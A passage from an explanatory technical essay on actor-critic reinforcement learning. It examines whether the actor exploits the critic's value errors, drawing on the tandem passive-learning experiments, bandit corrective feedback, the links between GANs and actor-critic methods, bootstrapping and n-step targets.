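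So the ordinary loop left the critic more sensitive around the actor's choices than it needed to be. If retraining on new experience worked as well as adversarial training, the synthetic data should have improved the critic less. The result also makes it less likely that the network was incapable of a smoother fit, since the same kind of network achieved one with different data.

However, the test compares two predictions without checking either against a measured return. A critic that predicted the same value for every action would pass but be useless to the actor. Some sensitivity may also be correct, because a small change in torque can make a humanoid fall over. Both versions faced the same tasks, but they learned different policies, so they had different true values to predict. Both also trained on the actor's new experience, so the test does not show how much robustness the ordinary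 loop provides compared with no corrective data.

### Why the search is only "quasi adversarial"

Voelcker and colleagues call the actor's search "quasi adversarial" because nothing requires the actor to choose an action close to one in the replay buffer. The search lacks PGD's projection step, so the actor can choose any action in the physical range, perhaps full torque in every joint, even when all the stored actions in similar states were gentle.

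*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a real adversary to reinforcement learning. The adversary disturbs a fixed policy's action by at most ε, using 30 steps of PGD to search for the disturbance with the lowest predicted value. This tests how badly the policy can do when something interferes with its actions. An actor, by contrast, changes its actions to raise the predicted value, and ε doesn't limit those changes.

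For a classifier, the limit on how far an attacker may change an input keeps the label copied from the original valid. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image into uniform grey, which has no correct label. The critic doesn't need a limit for this reason, because the environment can evaluate any action the program carries out. But without a limit, there is no fixed set S over which low loss would give a guarantee, and the actor can reach regions where the critic has hardly any data.

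Neural networks can be badly wrong about inputs far from their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier. It assigned more than 50 per cent probability to some digit for 98.35 per cent of them, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8 per cent. They again attributed the errors to the networks being nearly linear, because a linear model's predictions become more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. They trained a network that made no such mistakes on random noise, but changing a noise image by a single gradient step could still fool it. If critics behave similarly, correcting the predictions for some untried actions may leave errors in the predictions for very similar actions.

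The correct answers also change during actor-critic training. The correct label for a picture of a 3 stays the same as the classifier changes, but the correct Q depends on the policy. Suppose that an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state from which the current policy earns a return of 5. With γ = 0.9, its correct value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the policy later learns to earn 10 from that state, the correct value becomes 10, and a critic that still predicts 5.5 is too low by 4.5, although it was right before. Retraining must therefore keep up with a changing policy as well as remove the errors that the actor exploits.

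### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is even closer in structure to the actor-critic loop. It consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator trains on correctly labeled real and generated images. The generator trains to raise the discriminator's estimate for its own images, and it learns how from the discriminator's slope, just as DDPG's actor learns from the critic's.

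Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, made the connection exact by describing a reinforcement learning task that reproduces a GAN. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows either this image or a real one, at random, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one. A critic that predicts the reward from the image does the discriminator's job. A few adjustments complete the match:

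- The actor sees nothing of the state, since otherwise it could simply copy a real image.
- The critic uses the discriminator's loss for probabilities instead of a squared error.
- The algorithm rescales the slope that it passes to the actor.
- The actor does not learn from rounds in which the environment shows a real image.

In this task, the actor cannot influence the reward. If the environment shows real images half the time, every policy earns 0.5 on average, so the true policy gradient is always zero. The critic cannot learn this from its examples, which only show a correlation between certain image features and reward. When the actor adds those features to its images, the reward does not rise, and the critic learns to give such images lower values. The actor then has to find other features.

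In this construction, retraining the critic does work against the actor's latest move, but Pfau and Vinyals attribute the conflict to the actor's lack of influence over the reward. In an ordinary control task, the actor can increase its reward by acting better, and the two networks' objectives are usually complementary: a more accurate critic helps the actor, and the critic's objective doesn't favor lowering a prediction that turns out to be right. The construction shows that a GAN can be seen as a special kind of actor-critic method, not that actor-critic methods in general are adversarial. Actor-critic methods come closest to a GAN near a peak of the true value.

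The discriminator also has better labels than most critics. Each image is either real or generated, and there is no next state whose value must be estimated, so the discriminator does not bootstrap. Pfau and Vinyals therefore regard target networks as inapplicable to GANs. Even if a discriminator quickly corrects the errors a generator exploits, a critic that bootstraps may not correct the errors an actor exploits as quickly.

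An actor-critic algorithm can also be adversarial without setting the actor against the critic. *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic* (Flet-Berliac, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) adds a third network trained to predict the actor's actions, and gives the actor a bonus for being hard to predict. The bonus is meant to make the actor explore more varied behaviour, rather than to find errors in the critic.

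### Which errors the actor can reach

One could also object that the actor does not search for the critic's errors in general. It receives gradients only at states that earlier policies visited, whereas someone attacking a classifier can start from any image. A critic for a walking robot might greatly overrate lying upside down in a ditch, but if the robot has never been in a ditch, the buffer contains no such state, and no update trains the actor to exploit the error there. A trained actor also computes its action from the current state, using what it learned from past updates, without searching for the action the critic rates highest.

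The objection is right about states, but the actor can still exploit the critic's errors through its choice of actions. A score-based update directly changes the probabilities of only the actions that the policy has sampled, although this also affects similar actions. A pathwise update follows the critic's slope from the current action towards actions that the program may never have tried in that state. The next update follows the slope at the new action and can move further.

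For example, suppose the buffer contains actions between −0.2 and 0.2 for one state. The critic has learned that value rises with the action in this range, and its prediction keeps rising in a straight line outside it. The true value peaks at 0.2 and then falls. An actor that starts at 0.1 and moves by 0.01 per update reaches the edge of the data after 10 updates and an action of 1 after 90. The predicted value rises at every step. No new reward will correct the prediction unless the program returns to this state or a similar one in the meantime.

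Voelcker and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the buffer covers both the old and the new policy well. Suppose the two policies start in the same state but then take different routes. The buffer contains each policy's actions on its own route, but it may contain no example of what happens when the new policy acts in a state on the old route. The critic's training targets still use the critic's own predictions for those combinations of state and action.

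They tested the critic on such combinations with a simulated dog that was learning to walk. During training, they set aside about 5 per cent of the transitions. They later returned the simulator to the states in these transitions and ran the current actor's action in each. The critic's loss was higher for these new actions than for the actions originally taken in the same states, so the critic was less reliable at the actions the actor preferred. Because of bootstrapping, this loss measures only whether the critic is consistent with one real step, not with the full return.

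The actor can also reach the critic's errors about unfamiliar states indirectly. If the critic predicts a large reward for jumping into the ditch, it can lead the actor to jump from the path. If the robot jumps, states from the ditch enter the buffer, and later updates can train the actor on what to do there.

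## When trying an overrated action corrects the critic

Retraining is most likely to remove an exploited error in a task that ends after a single action. The return then equals the reward, so the whole label comes from the environment, with no later rewards for the critic to predict. Researchers call such a task a bandit, or a contextual bandit if the program observes a state before it acts.

### Correction in a bandit

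Suppose a bandit offers three actions that always pay 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The critic's estimates are 1.0, 0.8 and 2.0, so it greatly overrates the third action. The actor is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each try, the critic updates its estimate for that action:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

With a learning rate α of 0.5, the first rounds go as follows:

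| Round | Action taken | Reward | Estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | third | 0.2 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 |
| 2 | third | 0.2 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.65 |
| 3 | first | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.65 |

The actor chose the third action because its estimate was too high, and the rewards from that action then lowered the estimate until the actor returned to the first. The actor lost 1.6 in total reward, because it twice earned 0.2 instead of 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the actor would need eight tries to give up the third action and would lose 6.4.

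At the end, the critic still overestimates the third action by 0.45, and this error will remain because the actor no longer takes that action. Correction stops once the error is too small to affect the actor's choice.

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this process corrective feedback. They liken the overrated actions to "hard negatives", the examples that a model wrongly scores highly and therefore learns most from. In their contextual bandit, the critic at iteration k minimises

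E[ |Q_k(s, a) − Q*(s, a)| ], with a drawn from the current policy

where Q* is the true value, which here is just the reward. The more often the policy picks an action, the more weight the loss gives to the critic's error there.

Kumar and colleagues also measured the effect with a small neural network. At each iteration, they compared how often the policy visited each state with how much the critic's error had grown there. The two were negatively related until training converged at around iteration 25, so the error was falling in the states the policy visited. After that, the relationship fluctuated around zero. When they trained a critic on bootstrapped targets instead, the relationship was positive for long periods.

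The critic in the three-action example stores a separate number for each action, but training a neural network on one action can also change its estimates for the others. Suppose that whenever training lowers the third estimate, the first falls by a third as much. After two rounds the estimates are 0.55, 0.8 and 0.65, and the actor switches to the second action. It then earns 0.8 every round, exactly as the critic predicts. The critic now underestimates the first action, which is better than the second, but a greedy actor never tries it again and so can't discover the error.

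### Actions that the actor never tries

The critic can also underestimate an action from the start. If the separate estimates are again 1.0, 0.8 and 2.0, but the second action's true reward is 1.5, the greedy actor still tries the third action twice and then settles on the first. In every later round it gets 0.5 less than the second action would give. Retraining can't correct the underestimate, because the program never collects a reward from the second action.

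The usual remedy is exploration. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the program takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, it tries the second action by chance about once in 30 rounds. A single try raises that action's estimate from 0.8 to 1.15, above the first action's 1.0, so the actor then chooses the second action itself and the estimate climbs towards 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second action would need four chance tries to overtake the first, or about 120 rounds on average. In either case, exploration is needed only until the underrated action has the highest estimate.

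DDPG's exploration noise mostly tests actions close to the actor's own, so an underrated action far away may go untested throughout training.

When rewards are random, this asymmetry leaves a bias. Suppose two coins each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. A program tosses each coin once, then tosses the one with the better result again, picking at random if they tie. The average payout it records for either coin is 0.4375 in expectation, below the true average of 0.5. This happens because a coin that starts with a 1 is more likely to get a second toss, which tends to lower its average, while a coin that starts with a 0 is more likely to keep that 0 as its final estimate.

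*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows that this greedy procedure biases both estimates downwards. In its longer experiments, the bias for the best action quickly disappeared under a rule that favours uncertain actions, but levelled off under the greedy rule, which can keep choosing a worse action. But more careful exploration doesn't remove the bias for every action. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) reports simulations with three actions worth 1, 2 and 3 on average. After 200 rounds, the estimates for all three were too low on average under two standard exploration rules.

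These results are consistent with maximisation bias, which makes the highest estimate too high before the program tests its choice again. Repeated tests then bring that estimate down, while the estimates that are too low get little new data.

### Removing the feedback but keeping the data

Deep reinforcement learning differs from a bandit in many ways, so its success might come from plentiful, good data rather than from corrective feedback. Researchers can separate these explanations by training a second agent on the first agent's data. The second agent gets the same information about the environment, but its errors don't affect which actions the first agent tries.

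Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, did this with DDPG on Hopper. They compared three ways of supplying the data:

- In the final-buffer condition, the first agent trained for a million steps with strong exploration noise (Gaussian, with a scale of 0.5). The second agent then learned from everything the first had stored.
- In the concurrent condition, both agents trained side by side for a million steps from one buffer. Only the first agent added data to it, with a noise scale of 0.1.
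- In the imitation condition, an agent that had finished training collected a million transitions, and the second agent learned from those.

Each experiment was run with five random seeds, and the agents were tested every 5,000 steps, with results averaged over ten episodes. The second agent did significantly worse than the first in all three conditions, and in the concurrent condition the gap was large in every trial. The second agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged, while the first agent's remained stable.

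The concurrent condition is the most informative because the buffer was good enough for one DDPG agent to learn from. When the first agent's critic overrated a movement, the robot tried that movement and the buffer recorded what happened. The second agent's critic started from different random weights and overrated different movements, which the robot was unlikely to try.

In the imitation condition, the buffer held only an expert's behaviour. The second agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because its critic predicted high values for them. Fujimoto and colleagues call these mistakes about unfamiliar actions extrapolation error. They argue that the mistakes can be useful in ordinary training, because an overestimate leads the agent to collect data where the critic is uncertain. An agent trained on a fixed dataset collects no new data, so the mistakes remain.

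Two further results support this explanation. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, BCQ, generates actions similar to those in the buffer and then lets a network adjust them by at most Φ. On the imitation task, raising Φ, which let the agent move further from the recorded actions, lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

They also trained DDPG on 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour in two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, and it learned both. An agent can therefore learn without corrective feedback when the data already cover the actions it might overrate, but random behaviour rarely covers them in larger tasks.

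### The tandem experiments

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) took the concurrent experiment further by training the two agents on the same batches in the same order. The active agent played an Atari game and learned from its own experience. The passive agent learned from the active agent's experience and played only when the researchers tested it. The agents shared an architecture and learning rule, and differed only in their random initial weights. The researchers named the design after the tandem bicycle, on which only the front rider steers.

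The agents used Double DQN, a variant of DQN in which the current network selects the best next action and the target network estimates that action's value. They had no separate actor and took the action with the highest predicted value, apart from occasional random actions during data collection.

Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active ones. Pong was an exception among the four games the researchers studied most closely. They point out that it has only three actions and that in many states the choice of action has no lasting effect, so a wrong value often does no harm.

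After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75 per cent of states on average. Their networks tended to agree on the value of the active agent's preferred action, but less on the values of the alternatives. The 75 per cent figure probably exaggerates the damage, since several actions may be almost equally good in a given state. But the passive agent would still usually choose a different action from the one the active agent had mostly taken, and would rely on a value estimate that had hardly been tested against data.

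In only about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training. Failure therefore did not require large overestimates. Suppose the active agent's choice is worth 5.0 and another action is worth 4.0. If the passive critic predicts 5.0 and 5.1, it overestimates the second action by only 1.1, but its agent takes that worse action every time it reaches that state.

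To find out how much bootstrapping contributed, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on targets computed entirely from the active agent's networks, so both networks had the same inputs and targets throughout. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but performance improved only a little, and the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its main cause.

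### When every label is correct

The agents in a tandem pair start with different weights, and this small difference might grow during training. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore ran a forked version, in which they trained one agent normally for 25, 50 or 100 of its 200 training rounds and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data the original produced.

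At the moment of copying, the passive agent already played well, and its data came from its own current policy. Yet its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. In the variant with a frozen replay buffer, which held data from many successive versions of the policy, performance fell in much the same way but more slowly.

They then removed bootstrapping and trained the copy to predict complete (Monte Carlo) returns. Since the original's policy no longer changed, the correct values did not change either. The copy's average prediction error on the data became small, but when they let it choose actions by its new predictions, its performance collapsed. A network that started this training from random weights also reached a low error, but never played better than chance.

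If the critic's predictions had been exact for every action under the old policy, taking the best action could not have made the policy worse. The errors must have been in actions that had very little weight in the average.

Errors on rarely taken actions can add very little to a critic's average error. Suppose a frozen policy has four actions and takes a random one 1 per cent of the time. In a given state, it takes its preferred action A in 99.25 per cent of visits and each other action in 0.25 per cent. The critic correctly values A at 5 but values B at 7 when its true value is 3. If the other predictions are correct, the average absolute error over the data is only 0.0025 × 4 = 0.01, yet a greedy agent that uses this critic will take B on every visit.

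So the data need correct labels for the actions that the agent will choose after training, and training itself determines which actions those are. Even a large amount of data from the old policy mostly confirms the values of the actions that policy already chose.

Results from several variations on the tandem design fit this account. Passive agents did better relative to active ones when the active agent took more random actions, which tested the alternatives more often. Having the game sometimes randomly repeat the previous action instead of the agent's choice made no substantial difference. Ostrovski and colleagues had expected this, because such repetition shouldn't bring new actions into the data. Training the passive agent more often on the same data made it worse, so it wasn't simply undertrained.

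Training the passive network to copy the active network's predictions for all the actions in each state, instead of only for the action taken, greatly reduced the gap and eliminated it in some games. In others a gap remained, perhaps because small differences in behaviour still led the passive agent into states that the data did not contain.

The network's flexibility also matters. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer with the active agent and trained only its own last layer, it performed about as well as the active agent. The last layer is linear, so it has much less freedom than a whole deep network to produce wild predictions for rare actions.

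### Restoring the feedback

If missing feedback causes the failure, letting the passive agent act should fix it. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by having both agents play and fill separate buffers, then training the formerly passive agent on a mixture of the two. The gap became much smaller when 10 to 20 per cent of that agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50 per cent.

The four-action example shows why a small share of new data can have a large effect. The frozen policy's data contain action B in only 0.25 per cent of visits, while an agent that overrates B takes it in 99.25 per cent of its own visits. If a tenth of the data comes from that agent, and it and the frozen policy reach the state equally often, B's share rises to about 10 per cent, roughly 40 times what it was. The error of 4 then adds about 0.4 to the average error instead of 0.01, so training is much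 more likely to correct it. Once the estimate falls below 5, the agent stops taking B and starts testing whichever action it now rates highest.

The experiment doesn't fully prove that the agent's own data are special, because data from any second agent would also have made the mixture more varied. A condition with 10 per cent of the data from an unrelated third agent would have separated the two effects. But variety alone seems to help less. When Ostrovski and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the size of the passive agent's buffer, so that it held data from more versions of the active agent, the larger buffers mostly delayed the failure.

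Much larger collections of data may work better. Agarwal and others had earlier trained Atari agents successfully on the entire history of another agent's training. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that their own results differed because they used less data, since their buffer normally held only the latest million transitions.

### From Q-learners to actor-critic methods

The Atari agents were Q-learners that chose among a few separate actions, so the results may not transfer to methods such as DDPG. A greedy Q-learner switches to an overrated action as soon as that action's predicted value is the highest, whereas a pathwise actor like DDPG's moves toward it in small steps and may stop at a nearer peak in the critic's predictions. But the pathwise actor also has a continuous range of actions, and no dataset can test them all.

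The DDPG experiments show that the concurrent design also fails with a pathwise actor when the critic bootstraps. The experiments with complete returns removed bootstrapping but did not include a pathwise actor, so neither set tests a pathwise actor with a critic trained on another agent's complete returns. The argument about coverage gives no reason to expect this combination to be safe, since complete returns would still leave most of the actor's possible actions untested.

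*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) later repeated the tandem experiment on Atari with two different optimisers. The passive agents again did much worse, in most cases catastrophically. Their networks also represented the game with fewer independent features, but the difference was too small to explain the drop in performance. In a forked experiment, agents trained on Monte Carlo returns also declined, but on most games they declined less than agents trained with Q-learning. Correct labels therefore seem to reduce the failure more than Ostrovski and colleagues' results suggest, though they don't prevent it.

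*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to DreamerV3, an actor-critic method that learns a model of the environment from real data and trains its actor and critic on rollouts that the model generates. Across 31 tasks, including simulated robots and simple games, agents that learned only from another agent's data commonly did worse than the agent that had collected it. The generated rollouts followed the learner's own policy, but the model was unreliable in situations that the other agent had not encountered, so the actor could exploit the model's errors as well as the critic's.

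In one variation, Chen and colleagues gave the passive learner an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step. The passive learner still did worse than the active agent, slightly on a hopping task and by a lot on a four-legged robot. So a model corrected by the active agent's experience was not always enough for another actor.

Self-generated data again helped, and an extra 10 per cent of it was generally enough for the passive agents to match the active agents' performance. An adaptive version collected such data only when the model's error on the agent's own test episodes was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored data. It achieved similar results with an average of 5.67 per cent extra data, although this figure excludes the test episodes, which also require acting in the environment.

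Data from deliberate exploration also helped passive agents, even though they had not collected it. Passive agents trained on this data generally beat the active agents that explored, and on some tasks they matched an agent that had pursued the task reward from the start. On hard tasks, however, pure exploration gathered too much irrelevant experience, and mixing exploration with task reward could work better. On some tasks, passive agents hardly need data from their own actions. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, they could already solve the game and learned it faster than the active agent, so adding their own data brought no improvement.

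## Why a critic trained on its own predictions can stay wrong

In a bandit, the critic's training label is just the reward, so trying an overrated action soon lowers its estimate. In a longer task, the label has to estimate the return, which also includes later rewards. An algorithm can measure all of these rewards, some of them or only the first, and it uses the critic's own predictions for the rest. The fewer rewards it measures, the more the label depends on the critic it is supposed to correct.

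### How much of the return the target measures

All of these options are versions of the n-step target:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, μ(sₙ))

The target adds up n measured rewards and uses the critic's prediction for everything after them. With n = 1, this is DDPG's target. If the n steps reach the end of the episode, the prediction drops out and the target is a complete return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the options compare as follows:

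| Target | Weight on the critic's prediction | Noise from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One reward plus a prediction | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Ten rewards plus a prediction | 0.904 | 3.0 |
| A hundred rewards plus a prediction | 0.366 | 6.6 |
| Complete return | 0 | 7.1 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the target if every reward in a very long task has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

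Even when the target includes ten measured rewards, most of it still comes from the critic's prediction. In the earlier endless task, which gives a reward of 1 per step and has a value of 100, the ten rewards contribute about 9.6 and the prediction contributes about 90.4.

Complete returns are noisy, which is one reason not to use them all the time. Bootstrapping reduces the noise by pooling experience. If two rollouts leave the same state and arrive in different ones, the critic's predictions for those later states also reflect other rollouts that passed through them. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) shows that several rounds of short updates give less variance than one long update based on the same number of interactions. The benefit disappears if all the rollouts arrive in the same state. It has been hard to establish how efficient bootstrapping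 is in general, and *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that an earlier work listed this question among four major open problems.

Old data also distorts longer targets more. Suppose the buffer holds two consecutive steps from an earlier actor. In the second state, that actor took a poor action that ended the episode without reward, whereas the current actor would earn 5 from there. With γ = 0.9, a two-step target for the first action is too low by 4.5. A one-step target avoids this mismatch because it uses the critic's prediction for the current actor's action in the second state.

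*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mismatch is the sum of the advantages of the later stored actions. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the current policy's choice. If the current policy is nearly optimal, almost none of these advantages can be positive, so the errors add up instead of averaging out.

Schulman and colleagues' generalised advantage estimation lies between the extremes. It takes a weighted average of estimates of different lengths, with the weight shrinking by a factor of λ for each extra step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same kind of weighting for λ-returns, the equivalent average for training a critic. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the critic's predictions of later values have a total weight of 0.83, about the same as in an 18-step target.

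No value of λ suits every task. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a problem in which the program does not observe the full state. In that problem, a longer horizon removes the failure of one-step learning, but the change happens within a narrow range of λ that shifts with the length of the environment's memory.

*SACn* (2025) points out that the critic's prediction biases an n-step target until the critic converges. Bootstrapping would therefore cause only temporary errors if the critic's predictions always became correct eventually.

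### An error at the next state

Suppose that in state X the program can stop, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or continue, which gives no reward and leads to state Y. The only action in Y gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 0.9, so stopping is better. The critic correctly predicts 2 for stopping, but it predicts 10 for Y and 9 for continuing.

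The actor continues, and the one-step target for that action is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This equals the critic's prediction, so the loss is zero and repeatedly refitting the critic on this transition changes nothing. If the critic had started with the correct value of 0.9, refitting would have raised it to 9.

But an ordinary rollout doesn't end there. One step later, the program acts in Y, receives 1 and reaches the end of the episode, so the target for Y contains no prediction. If the algorithm updates X and then Y in each rollout, with a learning rate of 0.5, the estimates change as follows:

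| Rollout | Target for continuing | New estimate for continuing | New estimate for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 4.95 | 6.98 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 4.95 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 3.43 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 2.42 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.79 | 1.14 |

After the sixth rollout, the estimate for continuing is below 2, so the actor stops instead. If the critic had been trained on complete returns, the target for continuing would have been 0.9 from the start, and the actor would have switched after three rollouts. In this example, bootstrapping delays the correction but doesn't prevent it.

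### What can prevent the correction

The critic needs new labels for Y but may get few of them. Suppose continuing leads at random to one of 100 states like Y, each overrated by 9. Every rollout trains the estimate for X, but each of those states gets a new label only once in 100 rollouts on average. After 100 rollouts, they are still overrated by about 5.5 on average, whereas six rollouts reduced the error to 0.14 when there was a single Y. Meanwhile, the algorithm keeps training the estimate for X towards the average of the inflated predictions.

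A neural network also doesn't store a separate estimate for each state. Suppose the critic can't distinguish Y from another state, Z, which is worth 10 and which the program visits nine times as often. The single prediction that minimises the squared error is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, and more rollouts don't change it as long as the proportions stay the same. The one-step target for continuing from X then settles at 8.19, even if the network could represent the correct value of 0.9 for that action. Training on complete returns would give X the correct target but leave the error at Y.

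The replay buffer also makes errors harder to correct, because it keeps transitions into states that the current policy no longer reaches. The target for such a transition uses the critic's prediction for the action the current actor would take in the abandoned state, and no rollout tests that prediction. With a buffer of a million transitions, the algorithm can keep training towards it for up to a million steps. If this inflates the value of an action enough, the actor may return to the abandoned state and collect the data needed to test the prediction. Otherwise the error can spread unchecked to earlier states. Fujimoto and colleagues note in their TD3 paper that each gradient update reduces the error only on a small batch, with no guarantee about predictions outside it.

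### How small errors add up

Even a critic that nearly matches all its targets can be badly wrong about the return. Fujimoto and colleagues show this by keeping track of the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the one-step target and the prediction:

δ₀ = r₀ + γE[Q(s₁, a₁)] − Q(s₀, a₀)

Rearranging gives

Q(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + γE[Q(s₁, a₁)] − δ₀

The same equation holds for Q(s₁, a₁), with r₁ and δ₁. Substituting it gives

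Q(s₀, a₀) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Q(s₂, a₂) − δ₀ − γδ₁ ]

Repeating the substitution until the end of the episode removes the last prediction:

Q(s₀, a₀) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] − E[ δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … ]

The critic's prediction is therefore the expected return minus the discounted sum of all future temporal-difference errors. In the two-state example, δ is 0 at X and 1 − 10 = −9 at Y. The prediction for continuing is 0.9 − (0 + 0.9 × (−9)) = 9, as before.

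If every prediction along a long path exceeds its target by 0.1, the squared loss is only 0.01 per step, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted errors add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the errors had the same size but random, independent signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.7. An actor that moves towards overrated actions makes the errors more likely to share a sign. The sum also follows the current policy's future path, whereas the critic loss averages over the buffer, so the sum can be large even when the loss is low.

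Using more measured rewards in each update means the critic chains together fewer of its own predictions. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), a critic that treats h consecutive actions as one decision accumulates error in proportion to 1/(1 − γʰ) rather than 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and h = 10, the multiplier falls from 100 to about 10.5.

Park, Frans and colleagues tested the effect in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), using a task called combination lock. The task's states form a line. In each state, the correct action moves the program forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the program reaches the goal. The researchers trained one DQN with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets on fixed datasets that covered the task evenly.

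The two networks had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step network's predictions were much further from the true values. These errors grew with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower target networks helped little or not at all. Since the data covered every state and action, missing experience can't explain the result.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with wrong actions mixed into the data. On clean data, the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold as the line lengthened from 512 to 4,096 states. The 64-step critic avoided this growth, but it failed as soon as the data contained any wrong actions, even when 88 per cent of the recorded stretches had none.

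They summarise the trade-off in an approximate formula for the error at the start of an undiscounted task with H steps:

error² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

L is the average squared temporal-difference error for n-step targets, and A is the average advantage of the stored actions. The first term assumes that errors at different steps are only weakly correlated. If H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, a one-step critic has an error of about 3.2. Ten-step targets reduce this to about 1.3 if each stored action has an expected return 0.001 lower than the current policy's choice, but raise it to about 9.1 if the difference is 0.01. Longer targets can therefore replace one large error with another when the data are old.

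### Errors that grow where the policy goes

Kumar and colleagues argue that collecting data with the current policy can itself prevent the critic from correcting its errors. They illustrate this with a tree of seven states: a root, two states below it and four leaves. One action leads left and the other right, and the program receives a reward only at a leaf, where the episode ends.

Every episode visits the root, but a policy that picks branches at random visits any given leaf in only a quarter of episodes. The leaves are the only states whose targets are measured and contain no predictions. The critic therefore gets the most training at the root, where the target depends entirely on other predictions, and the least at each leaf.

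The critic in the example also divides the states into two groups, and changing its prediction for one state affects the rest of that group. Training the upper states on wrong targets can then spoil leaf values that were already correct, and learning fails to converge. If the algorithm instead trains the leaves first and works upwards, it backs up few wrong values and converges in a few iterations.

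Something similar seems to happen when the critic is a neural network. In one comparison of a bandit critic with a bootstrapped one, the bootstrapped critic's error tended to grow for long periods in the states the policy visited most, and the policy's return was poor. Both critics learned on a 16-by-16 grid and received every possible transition, so the policy determined only each transition's weight in the loss.

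The comparison uses only one run of each kind, and it doesn't prove that the visits caused the errors to grow. The policy may have visited some states because the critic's predictions for them were already rising. But since the critic had every transition, gaps in its data can't explain the failure.

In further gridworld tests, weighting transitions by the current policy sometimes led the critic to settle far from the correct values, even though the network could represent those values. Weighting transitions as a replay buffer would caused this less often, but training was unstable. The error could rise sharply even when the policy was close to optimal. Learning was especially poor when rewards were sparse.

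These tests measure the critic's error against the optimal values, Q*, rather than the current policy's returns. A critic that correctly predicts a poor policy's low returns still has an error by this measure. The error can therefore rise without a rise in the overestimation that an actor exploits.

### The exponential lower bound

The seven-state tree is the basis of a theorem. It concerns binary trees of depth H, with about 2ᴴ states, in which a single action at one of the leaves pays 1 and everything else pays 0. Kumar and colleagues state that Q-learning needs on the order of γ⁻ᴴ rounds of refitting to learn the optimal values, if it learns them at all. The result is meant to hold whether the algorithm weights transitions by the current policy or by the average of all past policies. It relies on these assumptions:

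- The critic is a linear function of fixed features, which can represent the optimal values almost exactly.
- Each round finds the exact weighted least-squares fit, and the critic's weights start near zero.
- The algorithm has access to every transition, so exploration plays no role.
- The policy gives every action at least some minimum probability.

The policy rarely reaches the one leaf with a reward, so the only informative label has very little weight in the fit.

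For γ = 0.99, the factor γ⁻ᴴ is only 1.1 at depth 10 and 2.7 at depth 100, but about 23,000 at depth 1,000. With a minimum action probability of 1 per cent, Kumar and colleagues put the bound at around a billion for 1,000 steps, a common episode length in simulated robot tasks. However, a binary tree of that depth has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states and only one of its leaves gives a reward, whereas a running robot receives a reward at every step and can earn some reward with many different movements.

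The bound must depend on features that states share, because rare visits alone would not produce it. If the critic had a separate entry for each state and action, an exact fit would match every target, however small its weight.

The published proof also has a weak step. It bounds how much the critic can learn in one round by dividing by the overall size of a matrix, but a large matrix can still have a large inverse if it is small in some direction, and rare visits can produce such a direction. The trees are good evidence that learning can be slow, but the exponential rate needs a better argument.

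### Giving less weight to unreliable targets

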